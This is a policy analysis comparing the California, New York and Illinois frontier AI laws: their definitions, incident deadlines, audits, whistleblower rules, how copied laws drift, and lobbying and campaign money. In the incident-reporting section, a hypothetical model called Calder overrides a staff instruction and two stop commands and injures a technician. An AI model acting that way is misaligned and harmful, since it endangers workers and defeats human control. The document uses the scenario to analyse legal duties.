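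Agency rules seem the most practical way to maintain the tests, even though the first change would take longer. The three legislatures would have to agree only once, on the agencies' rulemaking power and its limits. The agencies could then update the tests together, much as three insurance commissioners issued the AI bulletin within twelve weeks. New York will have some of the expertise, because a new research center at SUNY Binghamton, backed by $55 million, will evaluate advanced models and work with DIGIT. But the agencies that run the frontier AI laws have no national association to write the common text, unlike the insurance and bank regulators, which each had one.

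## How closely the copied laws match, and whether they stay alike

The definitions in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws match almost word for word, but the deadlines, penalties and registration rules differ. The states could revise their laws together more easily if all three started from the same text.

Even the matching parts may drift apart. Drift can start when a legislature edits the text it is copying, and later amendments, agency rules and court rulings can add to it. The frontier AI laws are too new to show how far they will drift, so better evidence comes from older laws that states copied from one another, especially on consumer privacy.

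### Comparing the three statutes

The table compares the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's amended RAISE Act, and the text of SB 315 that the Illinois General Assembly sent to the governor. "Same duty" means the wording differs but a company would do much the same thing in each state.

| Provision | California | New York | Illinois | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
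| Covered models | More than 10^26 training operations | As California | As California | Same words |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $500 million | As California | As California | Same words |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | As California | As California | Same words |
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds | As California | As California | Same words |
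| Framework contents | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | As California | Same duty |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the state agrees to | As New York | Same duty |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Different duty |
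| Independent audit | None | None | Every year | Different duty |
| Registration and fees | None | Every two years, plus a share of the state's costs | Every year, plus a share of the state's costs | Different duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protections and a right to sue | No protections | Protections, apparently with no right to sue under the act | Different duty |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | Different amounts |
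| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency, with the Attorney General | Different bodies |

The provisions that match decide which companies, models and dangers the laws cover. Those that differ mostly concern how each state supervises the companies.

A small edit can still change what a copied definition covers. All three laws require a transparency report by the time a developer *deploys* a new model, which means making it available to outsiders. California and New York make an exception for outsiders who receive the model mainly to develop or evaluate it. Illinois added "researching" to that exception. A developer that gives a university an unreleased model so that scientists can study how it reasons might therefore have to publish a report first under the California and New York laws, but not under Illinois's.

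New York's RAISE Act also has two limits on its scope that SB 53 lacks. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

#### What Illinois took from each law

Illinois took text for its whistleblower section from California's law, and for its penalties and registration rules from New York's. It also seems to have copied a drafting mistake. New York's act sets daily fines for operating a "large frontier model" without registering, but defines only "frontier model" and "large frontier developer". Illinois's act uses the same undefined term in the same place.

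Other errors seem to come from rearranging California's sections. New York put the duty to send confidential summaries of internal risk in section 1422 of its act, but the clause that exempts those summaries from public-records requests refers to section 1421. A similar clause in Illinois covers employees' reports made under section 30, but the whistleblower protections are in section 20. Courts would probably correct both mistakes, but the documents involved are among the most sensitive the states will hold. A committee that read the text line by line might have caught the errors.

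The whistleblower provisions differ more than they appear to. Illinois's law and California's SB 53 both require an anonymous reporting channel inside the company, with the same monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine cites that channel in describing Illinois's protections as stronger. California also gives employees remedies that Illinois left out. If an employee in California shows that a protected report contributed to a firing, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired the person anyway. A court can also award legal fees to an employee who wins.

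Illinois's act has no such provisions and expressly creates no private right to sue. An engineer in Chicago would therefore probably have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

SB 53 contains two definitions of a critical safety incident. The one for whistleblowers is broader, since it also covers stolen model weights that lead to property damage and isn't limited to frontier models. Illinois uses the narrower definition throughout.

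Illinois's statute limits the audit to one section, which covers frameworks, transparency reports and internal-risk summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor could approve a company that had failed to report an incident. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audit more broadly, as a check on compliance with the act.

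### One incident under three reporting rules

Suppose a large developer called Calder sells its newest model across the country and also uses it to run the cooling system at a data centre in Texas. On Monday 6 March 2028, staff tell the model to leave a pump off while a technician repairs it. The model restarts the pump and the technician breaks a hand.

Managers first blame a faulty switch. At 2 pm on Tuesday, engineers find from the logs that the model ignored the instruction and two further commands to stop. On Wednesday 15 March, internal investigators conclude that Calder had lost control of the model. All three laws count a loss of control that causes bodily injury as a critical safety incident, though none defines loss of control.

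| State | When the deadline starts | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | When Calder learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred | Friday 10 March, 2 pm |
| New York | At that point, or when Calder determines that an incident has occurred | Probably Friday 10 March, 2 pm |
| California | When Calder discovers the incident | 22 March if that was Tuesday, or 30 March if it was the end of the investigation |

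New York's wording could cause a dispute, because Calder might argue that it can wait for its investigation to finish and report by 18 March. That reading would make the "reasonable belief" test almost redundant, since a company will nearly always have grounds for belief before it reaches a formal conclusion. Illinois avoided the problem by keeping only the "reasonable belief" test.

The reports would be nearly identical. Each state requires the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies as an incident. Calder could write one page and send it to four offices, since Illinois requires a copy for its Attorney General as well as its emergency agency. If Calder missed every deadline, the three states could seek a combined maximum of $3 million for a first violation in each. Missing the deadlines for a second incident could cost up to $7 million, because New York and Illinois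 set higher maximum penalties for repeat violations.

If the model still controlled machinery near other workers, Calder would also have to give the 24-hour warning about imminent danger. None of the three laws requires that warning to go to the state's own AI regulator, so one call to the right emergency service in Texas could probably satisfy all three.

New York might not hear about the incident if Calder's model were unreleased and ran only in California and Texas, because New York's act wouldn't apply. The act would probably apply if employees used the model from a New York office. California's and Illinois's reporting rules don't have this geographic limit. The gap matters because unreleased models can cause serious incidents, as the Hugging Face attack showed.

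The laws also differ on who else can see a report. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities", which seems to include other states' agencies. California and Illinois list their own legislature, governor and state agencies, and the federal government, as recipients. Narayan's proposed sharing plan therefore fits New York's law better than the other two.

### When a federal report can count

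Each law has a clause that lets a developer use a federal standard to meet some of its state duties. As Morrison Foerster explains, the process has three steps:

1. The state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is substantially equivalent to the state's requirements, or stricter.
2. The developer declares that it will follow the federal standard.
3. Following that standard then counts as complying with the state duty, and failing to follow it violates state law.

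The third step could make voluntary federal guidance binding on a developer that chose to rely on it. A state attorney general could then seek penalties if the developer didn't follow the guidance, even though no federal agency could enforce it.

In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reports. New York still requires developers to send the state a copy of every incident report they file with the federal government under this arrangement. Illinois's clause can cover the whole act, but only if the federal standard requires equivalent independent audits.

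California's and New York's agencies *may* designate a federal standard, but Illinois's agency *shall* designate at least one. No federal standard seems to meet Illinois's conditions yet. Latham & Watkins notes that in June 2026 President Trump set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models. The firm thinks a federal framework could qualify if the administration went further and required audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

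Differences between the states could also lead them to different decisions about the same federal rule. California could accept the 15-day deadline in the draft Great American AI Act, but New York and Illinois would have trouble calling it equivalent to their 72-hour deadlines. The draft also omits incidents in which a model deceives its developer, which gives all three states a reason to refuse to treat it as equivalent.

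Morrison Foerster sees a legal advantage in these clauses. Courts sometimes find that a federal law displaces state law even though Congress never said so, usually because the two conflict. A state law that accepts equivalent federal rules is less likely to conflict with them.

None of the three states treats another state's law this way. If Calder reported to Illinois on Friday morning, it would still have to report to New York that day, even though Illinois had the same information under almost the same rule.

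### A national standard or fragmentation

Davis Wright Tremaine sees the laws as a de facto national standard. Latham & Watkins expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only "modest adjustments" for Illinois until audits begin in 2028. Law firms earn money from complicated compliance work, so their view that these laws create little such work deserves some weight.

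Omaar takes the opposite view in *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank. Omaar argues that a law that almost matches California's creates "a death by a thousand cuts". Developers must file twice about the same risks, and New York also charges fees and requires them to name their major owners. Omaar calls this a compliance tax that takes money away from safety research.

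The complaint about duplicate filings is correct, as the Calder example shows. But a framework detailed enough for New York should also satisfy California, and the company has to publish it only once, so Omaar goes too far in saying that meeting one state's requirements doesn't satisfy the other's. Omaar also lists whistleblower protections as a feature the two laws share, but New York's final act has none.

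Omaar's broader objection is that one of the two states must be wrong. Either California's reporting deadline is too long or New York's shorter one is unnecessary. On this view, each state has written its own provisional judgment into law instead of refining a shared one.

Against that argument, a later state may improve on an earlier one's law. Illinois, for example, adopted New York's deadline and clarified when it starts. The laws also leave most technical judgments to the developers, who can update their frameworks without new legislation. The American Enterprise Institute supports mandated transparency for a similar reason, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

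The disagreement depends largely on what the three separate filings are compared with. They look wasteful next to a single federal report, which Omaar prefers, but quite orderly next to New York's original law, which had its own definitions. According to Jones Walker, that law treated unauthorized use of a frontier model as a reportable incident, a category SB 53 lacks.

#### New York's next steps

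New York is the most likely of the three to create new differences soon, because its AI office can add duties by regulation. Duties suggested in the statute include reporting what happened after an incident. In November 2026, the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a dedicated unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). New York may therefore interpret the shared definitions before other states do. But if California and Illinois follow its guidance, the unit could help keep the three laws alike.

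*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that Governor Hochul said in September that the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". A duty to be able to shut down a model was among the most controversial parts of California's vetoed SB 1047, and CSIS found no such duty in the newer bills it compared from California, New York, Illinois and Michigan. New York's office probably couldn't impose one alone, since its power to add duties covers reporting and publication. The legislature would have to pass it, and New York would then have a major requirement that California and Illinois lack.

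### What happened to copied privacy laws

Consumer privacy laws show most clearly what copying produces over several years. Virginia passed its Consumer Data Protection Act in March 2021, borrowing heavily from a bill that had failed in Washington state. By the end of 2024, 18 states had broad privacy laws with Virginia's basic structure. That count excludes California's older law, which is built differently, and Florida's, which mostly applies to very large technology companies.

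The Uniform Law Commission approved its Uniform Personal Data Protection Act in July 2021, four months after Virginia enacted its privacy law. Legislators introduced the uniform act in Nebraska and a few other places, but no state appears to have enacted it. In 2024, Nebraska instead passed a privacy law that closely resembles Texas's.

The uniform act's content was a problem as well as its timing. Unlike Virginia's law, it gives people no right to have companies delete their data. It lets companies use data without asking if people would ordinarily expect the use or would substantially benefit from it, but requires express consent for unexpected uses of sensitive data. A legislator who chose the uniform act would have had to defend an unfamiliar system while other states were passing a familiar one.

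The uniform act let a company comply by following another jurisdiction's privacy law, if the state's attorney general found that law at least as protective. The frontier laws lack a similar clause, which would let New York accept the report that Calder had already sent to Illinois.

#### How the privacy laws drifted

Connecticut passed a stronger version of Virginia's law in May 2022, which gave states two main templates. Indiana and Kentucky stayed close to Virginia's, while Montana and New Hampshire drew more on Connecticut's. Other states made larger changes. The table lists some of the differences at enactment.

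| Question | Virginia, 2021 | Connecticut, 2022 | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many residents' data normally brings a company under the law? | 100,000 | 100,000 | 35,000 in Delaware; no number in Texas |
| Must companies obey a browser signal that opts a person out of data sales? | No | Yes, from 2025 | Yes in Montana and Texas; no in Indiana |
| How long does a company get to fix a violation before the state can sue? | 30 days | 60 days, until the end of 2024 | 90 days in Iowa |
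| Can companies use sensitive data, such as health information? | With consent | With consent | Unless the person opts out in Iowa; only if strictly necessary in Maryland |

Amendments then added to these differences. In 2025 Connecticut lowered its threshold to 35,000 people and extended the law to almost any company that handles sensitive data. Montana cut its threshold from 50,000 to 25,000 the same year. Virginia kept its main threshold but added limits on children's use of social media. Colorado's attorney general has also written detailed privacy regulations, which most of the other states' laws don't authorize anyone to do.

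The basic design has changed much less. All 18 laws distinguish companies that decide how to use data from those that process it for someone else, and all let people opt out of targeted advertising. None lets consumers sue companies that break it. A company can use one compliance program for most of the country, but the program needs a list of exceptions that grows nearly every year.

Some causes of this drift don't apply to frontier AI. Delaware has about a million residents, so a threshold of 100,000 would have exempted many companies that Virginia's law covers. The 10^26 threshold doesn't depend on a state's population, so small states have less reason to change it. Privacy laws also affect hospitals, banks, shops and charities, many of which ask legislators for exemptions, whereas only a few companies train frontier models.

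Party politics doesn't fully explain the drift either. Texas, Montana and Nebraska have Republican legislatures, yet all three require companies to obey the browser signal that Virginia's law leaves out.

#### Deadlines for reporting data breaches

Data breach laws are a closer match for incident reporting, and they show that copied laws can also become more alike again after diverging. The 2002 California law that other states copied required companies to notify people without unreasonable delay but set no deadline in days. Florida adopted a 30-day deadline in 2014, and Colorado, Washington and New York later did the same. California added a 30-day deadline in 2025, which took effect in 2026.

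So other states passed stricter laws before the state that wrote the original changed its own. But this took more than a decade, and other states still have longer deadlines or none. If California shortened its 15-day deadline for AI incidents to 72 hours, the three frontier laws would align on their most visible difference much sooner than the breach laws did.

### Uniformity without a uniform act

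Studies of limited liability companies (LLCs) provide the strongest academic evidence that state laws can become similar without central direction. LLCs protect their owners from most company debts, as corporations do, but can avoid corporate income tax. Wyoming passed the first LLC statute in 1977. Few states followed until 1988, when the Internal Revenue Service ruled that a Wyoming LLC could be taxed as a partnership. Nearly all the remaining states passed LLC statutes within the next eight years.

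The Uniform Law Commission did not approve its own act until 1994, so Kobayashi and Ribstein could study what states had done without one. In *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, they compared the statutes provision by provision to see whether states agreed more often where agreement was useful.

The value of agreement between state laws depends on whom a provision affects. A bank that lends to an out-of-state company needs to know who can sign for it, and learning a different rule for every state would be costly. The company's owners have less need for a uniform rule on dividing profits, because they can write their own terms.

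The statutes matched where matching was useful, which pure imitation can't easily explain. Legislators who copied the first available text would have agreed as much on points where matching was useless as on points where it was useful. The result suggests that they kept the parts where matching helped and changed others to suit themselves. This finding depends on the two researchers' judgment about which provisions benefit from uniformity, and both have generally favoured leaving such choices to the states.

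Federal tax rules also helped produce the uniformity, because a state's law would have offered businesses very little if companies formed under it could not be taxed as partnerships. At the time, a company qualified for that treatment only if it lacked at least two of four typical corporate features: limited liability, unlimited life, central management and freely transferable ownership. The new companies already had limited liability, so they could have only one of the other three. Many statutes therefore dissolved the company when an owner left and restricted the sale of ownership shares.

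In 1997 the IRS began letting these companies choose their tax treatment on a form. States no longer needed the restrictions, and many dropped them. An American Bar Association group had also published a prototype act in 1992, before the Commission finished its own, so legislators already had some guidance. The uniformity was still voluntary, but less spontaneous than the study's title suggests.

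### What keeps copies together

Copied laws are most likely to stay alike where changing them has an obvious drawback and little local benefit. The tax rules gave states this kind of reason to match. The 10^26 threshold also seems fairly likely to stay the same, because a different number would complicate compliance without helping any particular state's residents. Audits and short deadlines are more likely to vary, because a legislator can present them as extra protection for voters.

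A federal definition could keep the frontier laws alike, much as the tax rules did for company law. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to align its recommendations with any federal definition that fits the act's purposes. New York's and Illinois's agencies have no such instruction, so California might adopt the federal definition first, and its law would then differ from the other two until their legislatures acted.

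Lobbying can also slow drift when the affected companies want the same thing in every state. Frontier developers are few and well funded, and they can track bills in every state. But OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about the Massachusetts bill, and OpenAI has asked California to change SB 53. Legislators who want to depart from the common text can therefore find a major developer to support them.

New incidents are the most likely to make the laws diverge, because they expose gaps and put pressure on whichever legislature is in session. The definition of a critical safety incident is probably the shared provision most at risk of diverging. If the Massachusetts bill or OpenAI's proposed change to SB 53 becomes law before New York and Illinois are ready to follow, developers will have to check each incident against at least two definitions to know where to report it.

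## Who writes the common text, and whose interests it serves

A company that gets one clause into a text shared by several states gets it into all their laws at once. Matching laws therefore make lobbying more worthwhile, both for developers and for the advocates who want to restrain them.

Wansley (2015), in *Virtuous Capture*, calls an agency *captured* if it pursues the interests of the powerful firms it regulates instead of the public interest. Firms can also capture a statute while it is being drafted. Elhauge (1991), in *Does Interest Group Theory Justify More Intrusive Judicial Review?*, summarizes the underlying theory that organized groups have too much influence over legislators and use it to gain at other people's expense. A few frontier developers have a great deal at stake in how a statute defines a critical safety incident, a term most voters have never heard.

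Capture is hard to prove because a company can support a law because it's good, and a rule that suits the company may suit everyone else too. It helps to look at what changed between drafts and who wanted the change.

### The theory of private legislatures

Schwartz and Scott (1995), in *The political economy of private legislatures*, argued that the Uniform Law Commission and the American Law Institute work like legislatures, even though voters don't elect their members. Lawyers had long treated both bodies as disinterested experts. Schwartz and Scott used a method that political scientists had developed for ordinary legislatures, which works out which texts will win from what the participants want and the rules for proposing and voting.

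Their model made three predictions about these bodies:

- They tend to reject major reforms.
- When interest groups compete, they approve vague standards that leave the decision to judges, or they approve nothing.
- When one group dominates, they approve precise rules that favour it.

A dominant group wants precision because a precise rule leaves judges little room to reinterpret it later. Most members would also struggle to check a technical draft. At the time, the Institute spent at most a day and a half of its annual meeting on any one subject.

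Schwartz later wrote in *The Still Questionable Role of Private Legislatures* that the theory had correctly predicted that the Commercial Code's revised article on secured lending would contain mainly precise rules, and the revision of its article on sales mainly vague standards. But Schwartz and Scott described their evidence as largely "anecdote and impression", and it came almost entirely from business law. They did not want to abolish either body, and they thought the Commission did useful work on technical subjects where people agree about values and nobody stands to win or lose much.

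Frontier AI is probably not such a subject, since OpenAI and Anthropic disagree on who should examine a model. With developers, investors and safety groups all lobbying, the theory predicts a vague act or no act. A precise rule would not by itself be a sign of capture, though, since the sponsors of New York's original, stricter bill also used the very precise 10^26 threshold.

State legislatures, the alternative, have the same weakness. Kobayashi and Ribstein note that powerful groups can get legislatures to pass laws that society in general opposes, which is one reason they take private lawmaking seriously. Schwartz and Scott guessed that legislatures would still do better, because they have better ways to find facts and settle rival claims.

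### The software act that most states refused

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act is the clearest example of an industry shaping a uniform act. It began as a plan to cover software in the Uniform Commercial Code. In 1995 the Uniform Law Commission's Executive Committee overruled its own drafting committee and adopted the Business Software Alliance's proposal for a separate article of the Code, according to Kinstlick's *Examining the Impact of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA)* (2000). Kinstlick worked for Prudential, an insurer that bought a lot of software. Washington Technology (1997) reported a critic's complaint that industry had too much influence and that the draft removed protections for consumers and small businesses.

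The act did several things for software sellers:

- It made licence terms enforceable even if customers could read them only after paying.
- It let a seller shut down a customer's software remotely over an alleged breach, if the licence allowed this and the seller gave notice.
- It counted an emailed legal notice as received once it reached the customer's mail system, even if nobody ever saw it.

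Kaner (2000), in *Why You Should Oppose UCITA*, gives the example of a free Intel tool for putting photo albums on websites. More than 500 words into the licence, a clause gave Intel ownership of anything people made with the tool. Kaner, a lawyer who represented software customers, feared that UCITA would make such a clause enforceable against a company whose junior employee had downloaded the tool. A 1996 draft had excluded terms that would make an ordinary person refuse the licence, but the Commission's final act did not.

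The American Law Institute's members voted in 1998 to send the draft back for "fundamental revision", and the Institute withdrew in 1999. The Commission renamed the text and approved it on its own that July, after a dozen states had voted to shelve it.

The opponents were an unusual mix. Kaner lists 24 state attorneys general, the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, the two main professional societies for computing, and libraries. Kinstlick adds film studios, Boeing and Caterpillar, and says insurers' early estimates put their extra costs at tens of millions of dollars a year. Microsoft, Apple, Adobe and America Online supported the act, according to Computerworld (2000). Ring, who had chaired the drafting committee, defended it in *An Overview of the Virginia UCITA* (2001), arguing that without it every judge would have to invent rules case by case.

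Virginia and Maryland passed UCITA in 2000. In Virginia, an advisory committee that included the chair of UCITA's drafting committee recommended the act to the legislature after what Kinstlick calls a "very brief study". Maryland's attorney general was among the act's opponents.

Only two states had adopted the act, but others worried because a seller anywhere could write into its licence that Virginia law applied. Iowa passed a law in 2000 voiding such clauses in contracts with its residents. West Virginia and North Carolina passed similar "bomb-shelter" laws in 2001, and Vermont did so in 2003. That August the Commission stopped promoting the act, according to the American Library Association's *NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA and Press Release* (2003). The Commission's president blamed "intense and incessant politics". The head of the opposing coalition replied that it was "the wrong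 act as well as the wrong time".

Software publishers got much of the text they wanted in UCITA, then lost in nearly every state. The need to win over each legislature can therefore stop a draft that an industry has captured. UCITA failed because it threatened large, well-organized companies that could pay for lobbyists in many capitals. A weak definition of an AI incident, by contrast, would cost Boeing or an insurer nothing until something went badly wrong. Most of the opposition would have to come from attorneys general and safety groups, which have much less money.

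### Who copies bills, and from whom

In 2019, USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published a two-year investigation of *model bills*, which outside groups write for legislators to introduce. The two newspapers used software to compare known model bills with nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress. They found at least 10,000 bills introduced over eight years that were copied almost entirely from models, and more than 2,100 of them became law.

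The copies made up only about 1% of the bills. But the software looked for identical wording, so it missed bills that rephrased a model's ideas, and it could only find copies of models the reporters already had. In a separate search for repeated phrases, the Center found tens of thousands of bills with matching language.

More than 4,000 of the copied bills benefited industry. Others helped soldiers vote or toughened sentences for human traffickers, so readers cannot judge a bill by whether it was copied. It is more worrying that some sponsors knew so little about their bills. Of the more than 50 sponsors the reporters interviewed, 20 either did not know where their bill came from or claimed to have written at least part of it. A Colorado senator who introduced a bill on asbestos lawsuits relied on an expert witness without knowing that the witness was a paid consultant for the U.S. Chamber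 of Commerce's legal arm.

Backers of one of the copied bills used states to influence Congress before OpenAI adopted the same strategy. "Right to Try" laws let terminally ill patients ask for drugs that regulators have not fully approved. A for-profit chain of cancer hospitals took the idea to the Goldwater Institute, a conservative group in Arizona, which tried to get it passed in as many states as possible to put pressure on Congress. Forty-one states passed it, and a federal version became law in 2018. Its backers presented the campaign as a patients' cause, whereas OpenAI openly campaigns under its own name.

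*Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) examines which legislators copy bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and mostly Republican legislators write model bills together. At the time, legislators paid $50 a year to belong, while companies paid $7,000 to $25,000.

Hertel-Fernandez compared ALEC's model bills with the bills that 1,236 legislators in ten states sponsored in 1995. Junior legislators with no committee leadership posts took about 17% of their bills from ALEC, compared with 7% for those who held three or more. Among the most conservative legislators, the shares were 35% and 10%. Committee leaders have more staff, so Hertel-Fernandez concludes that legislators copy partly because they lack help. One Oregon representative's only staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and a part-time aide.

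The study covers one group in one year, and it can't show that more staff would have led those legislators to write their own bills. Still, it suggests that as frontier AI laws spread to more states, they will depend more on outside drafters. California and New York have full-time legislatures with large staffs. A part-time legislator in a small state is more likely to take a ready-made bill, and few people on any legislature's staff know much about loss of control.

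Copying an enacted statute is safer in one respect than copying an unpublished draft, because legislators in other states can read the record of the debate over it, if they take the time. SB 53 went through public hearings, and committee analysts recorded what opponents wanted removed.

### Who a compact commission answers to

Each state in the insurance compact has one seat on its commission, normally filled by the state's chief insurance regulator. Governors appoint most of these regulators, and voters elect some. The commission has separate advisory committees for consumers and the industry. No electorate can vote out the whole commission, so people who dislike one of its standards have to persuade their own state to opt out.

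The commission does not always side with the industry. In August 2026 its members approved Colorado's exception to the long-term care standards over the objections of a life insurers' trade group. But the commission has a reason to keep insurers satisfied, because their fees fund it and they can file with individual states instead. A frontier AI compact could avoid this incentive by making the joint filing compulsory and fixing each developer's fee in the statute.

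Staffing would be harder to protect from developers' influence. Many of the people who can judge a developer's evidence about a dangerous model work for a developer, used to, or might want to. A commission could ban its staff from joining a company they had recently examined, but the ban would shrink an already short list of candidates. State agencies that act alone to regulate frontier AI face the same problem.

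### Who shaped the frontier AI laws

California lets outside groups officially sponsor bills, and safety groups including Encode sponsored SB 53. Developers did most of their lobbying later. Politico reports that California and New York passed their laws after "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists", and the laws largely reflect the company's preferences. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53.

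| Law or bill | Who produced the text | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Senator Scott Wiener, with safety groups as sponsors | Legislators dropped audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Senator Gounardes and Assembly Member Bores | Governor Hochul got most of it replaced with California's text |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislators, with help from Secure AI Project | Audits stayed in, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it |
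| Massachusetts Senate measure | A Senate committee, then Senator Rush | Undecided; Anthropic and Encode support it, while OpenAI and Google oppose it |

Developers' influence on the California and New York bills shows mainly in what legislators removed. Developers do not seem to have written the first drafts in either state. Governors were the best people to lobby, because one person could decide what happened to a bill that hundreds of legislators had debated. When New York then adopted California's text, it also adopted the concessions that opponents had won in California.

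Relations between the two sides were sometimes hostile. Politico reports that OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, in 2025 over his work on the California law. Smaller groups may hesitate to oppose a company that can subpoena them, whatever the subpoena's legal merits.

I don't think the three laws amount to regulatory capture in the strict sense. They impose new duties on developers, and Illinois added audits that California had dropped under pressure. But all three let each developer write the safety framework it has to follow, so even a uniform statute can hold one company to stricter rules than its rival.

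Illinois's audits could change the politics later. Wansley argues that when powerful groups block a justified rule, legislators can sometimes make progress by creating a group that profits from the rule. Audit firms will earn money from the Illinois law, so they will have reason to defend it if developers turn against it, though they would also have reason to defend audits that achieve nothing.

### The campaign money behind federal preemption

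Some of OpenAI's leaders are also paying for a campaign to override state laws. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI-focused *super PACs*, gets much of its money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from the investors behind Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the legislators who push them.

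Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, ran for Congress in 2026 and lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future and its main rival, Public First, spent $21.3 million for or against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an Intercept analysis, 2026, as summarized in Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

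Public First supports AI safeguards and has received money from Anthropic. In July, its advocacy arm began a $15 million project to win over Republicans (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave a total of more than $180 million to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors (Campaign Legal Center, 2026, *The AI Industry's Influence Operation*).

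*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that most of what AI and cryptocurrency groups spent on competitive races went to candidates who lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost. Such spending can still discourage legislators. A state representative who plans to run for Congress has seen what happened to Bores, and can avoid the risk by sponsoring a milder bill or none.

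Brockman donates personally, and his goals may differ from those of OpenAI's state lobbyists. Stan thinks the two campaigns fit together because both aim to control "who holds the pen", whether in the statehouses or in Congress. Both could lead to a single national rule that OpenAI helped to write.

### Model bills on AI

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. The bill deals with lawsuits after harm has occurred, not with transparency. It would make a frontier model a "product" under state law and its developer the manufacturer, so people harmed by a defective model could sue the developer much as they would sue a carmaker.

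Courts would look at how well people could control the model, what safety measures the developer had, and how the developer had tested the model before release. Developers could not use contracts to make their business customers pay for these lawsuits. Developers would have to keep test results and incident reports for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them.

The bill would work alongside a copy of SB 53 but would make complying with it more consequential. An injured person's lawyer could check whether the developer had kept the promises in its published safety framework. Following state regulations would not by itself protect the developer from liability.

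Its definitions would also add to the differences between states. The bill covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the number is in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. It separately covers models that could cause death, serious injury or severe psychological harm if they ran without meaningful human control. Many models below SB 53's threshold might qualify. A state that passed both laws would have two definitions of a frontier model.

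ALEC, by contrast, offers a model Right to Compute Act, which would allow a state to restrict the lawful private use of computing power only where the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Montana passed a similar law in 2025. A copy of SB 53 would probably be compatible with such a law, because requiring developers to publish a framework doesn't restrict anyone's use of computers. A ban on releasing unsafe models would be harder to justify. Legislators can therefore choose among ready-made AI bills from several sides, of which OpenAI's preferred text is only one.

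### Whether developers should help write the rules

Developers have information that legislators need. Even the Future of Life Institute's bill declares that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the training data, test results and design choices that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. A committee that refused to talk to them would probably write a worse definition of an incident.

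Help of this kind is seldom neutral. Hall and Deardorff (2006) argue in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, by giving them information and doing work their staff has no time for. On this view, OpenAI can influence legislation without changing anyone's mind, because its help lets a senator who wants a mild law get more done than one who wants a strict law, unless groups like Encode can offer the second senator as much help.

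Technical knowledge also bears on only some of what these laws decide. Engineers can say whether 72 hours is long enough to find out why a model ignored an instruction, but they have no special insight into whether the maximum penalty should be $1 million or $10 million, yet California cut that figure too. Legislators could rely on developers for technical questions and give their views much less weight on questions such as penalties.

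Disagreements between developers also help. Anthropic supports frequent evaluations, while OpenAI says they would delay useful models, so Massachusetts legislators can ask each company to respond to the other's claims. This is less useful where the companies share an interest, such as keeping penalties low.

Open support is easier to judge than hidden drafting. When OpenAI writes to Massachusetts lawmakers to recommend Illinois's approach, opponents can answer the letter. The Colorado senator with the asbestos bill had no such warning about his expert. But openness did not make UCITA balanced. Kaner attended the drafting meetings from 1996 and found the committee's responses to criticism "disappointing". Critics did gain several years to study the act and organize against it before it reached most legislatures. They have much less time to do that when three states copy a statute in nine months.

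An endorsement also shows only which bill a company can accept in the end, not what it asked a governor's office to remove beforehand. Marley reports in *If corporations write a bill, should lawmakers have to tell you?* that critics of model bills want legislators to disclose when a corporation wrote the text. For frontier AI laws, it would be more useful to publish the edits that companies and advocates propose, including those they send to governors, so that readers could see who asked to remove the audits.
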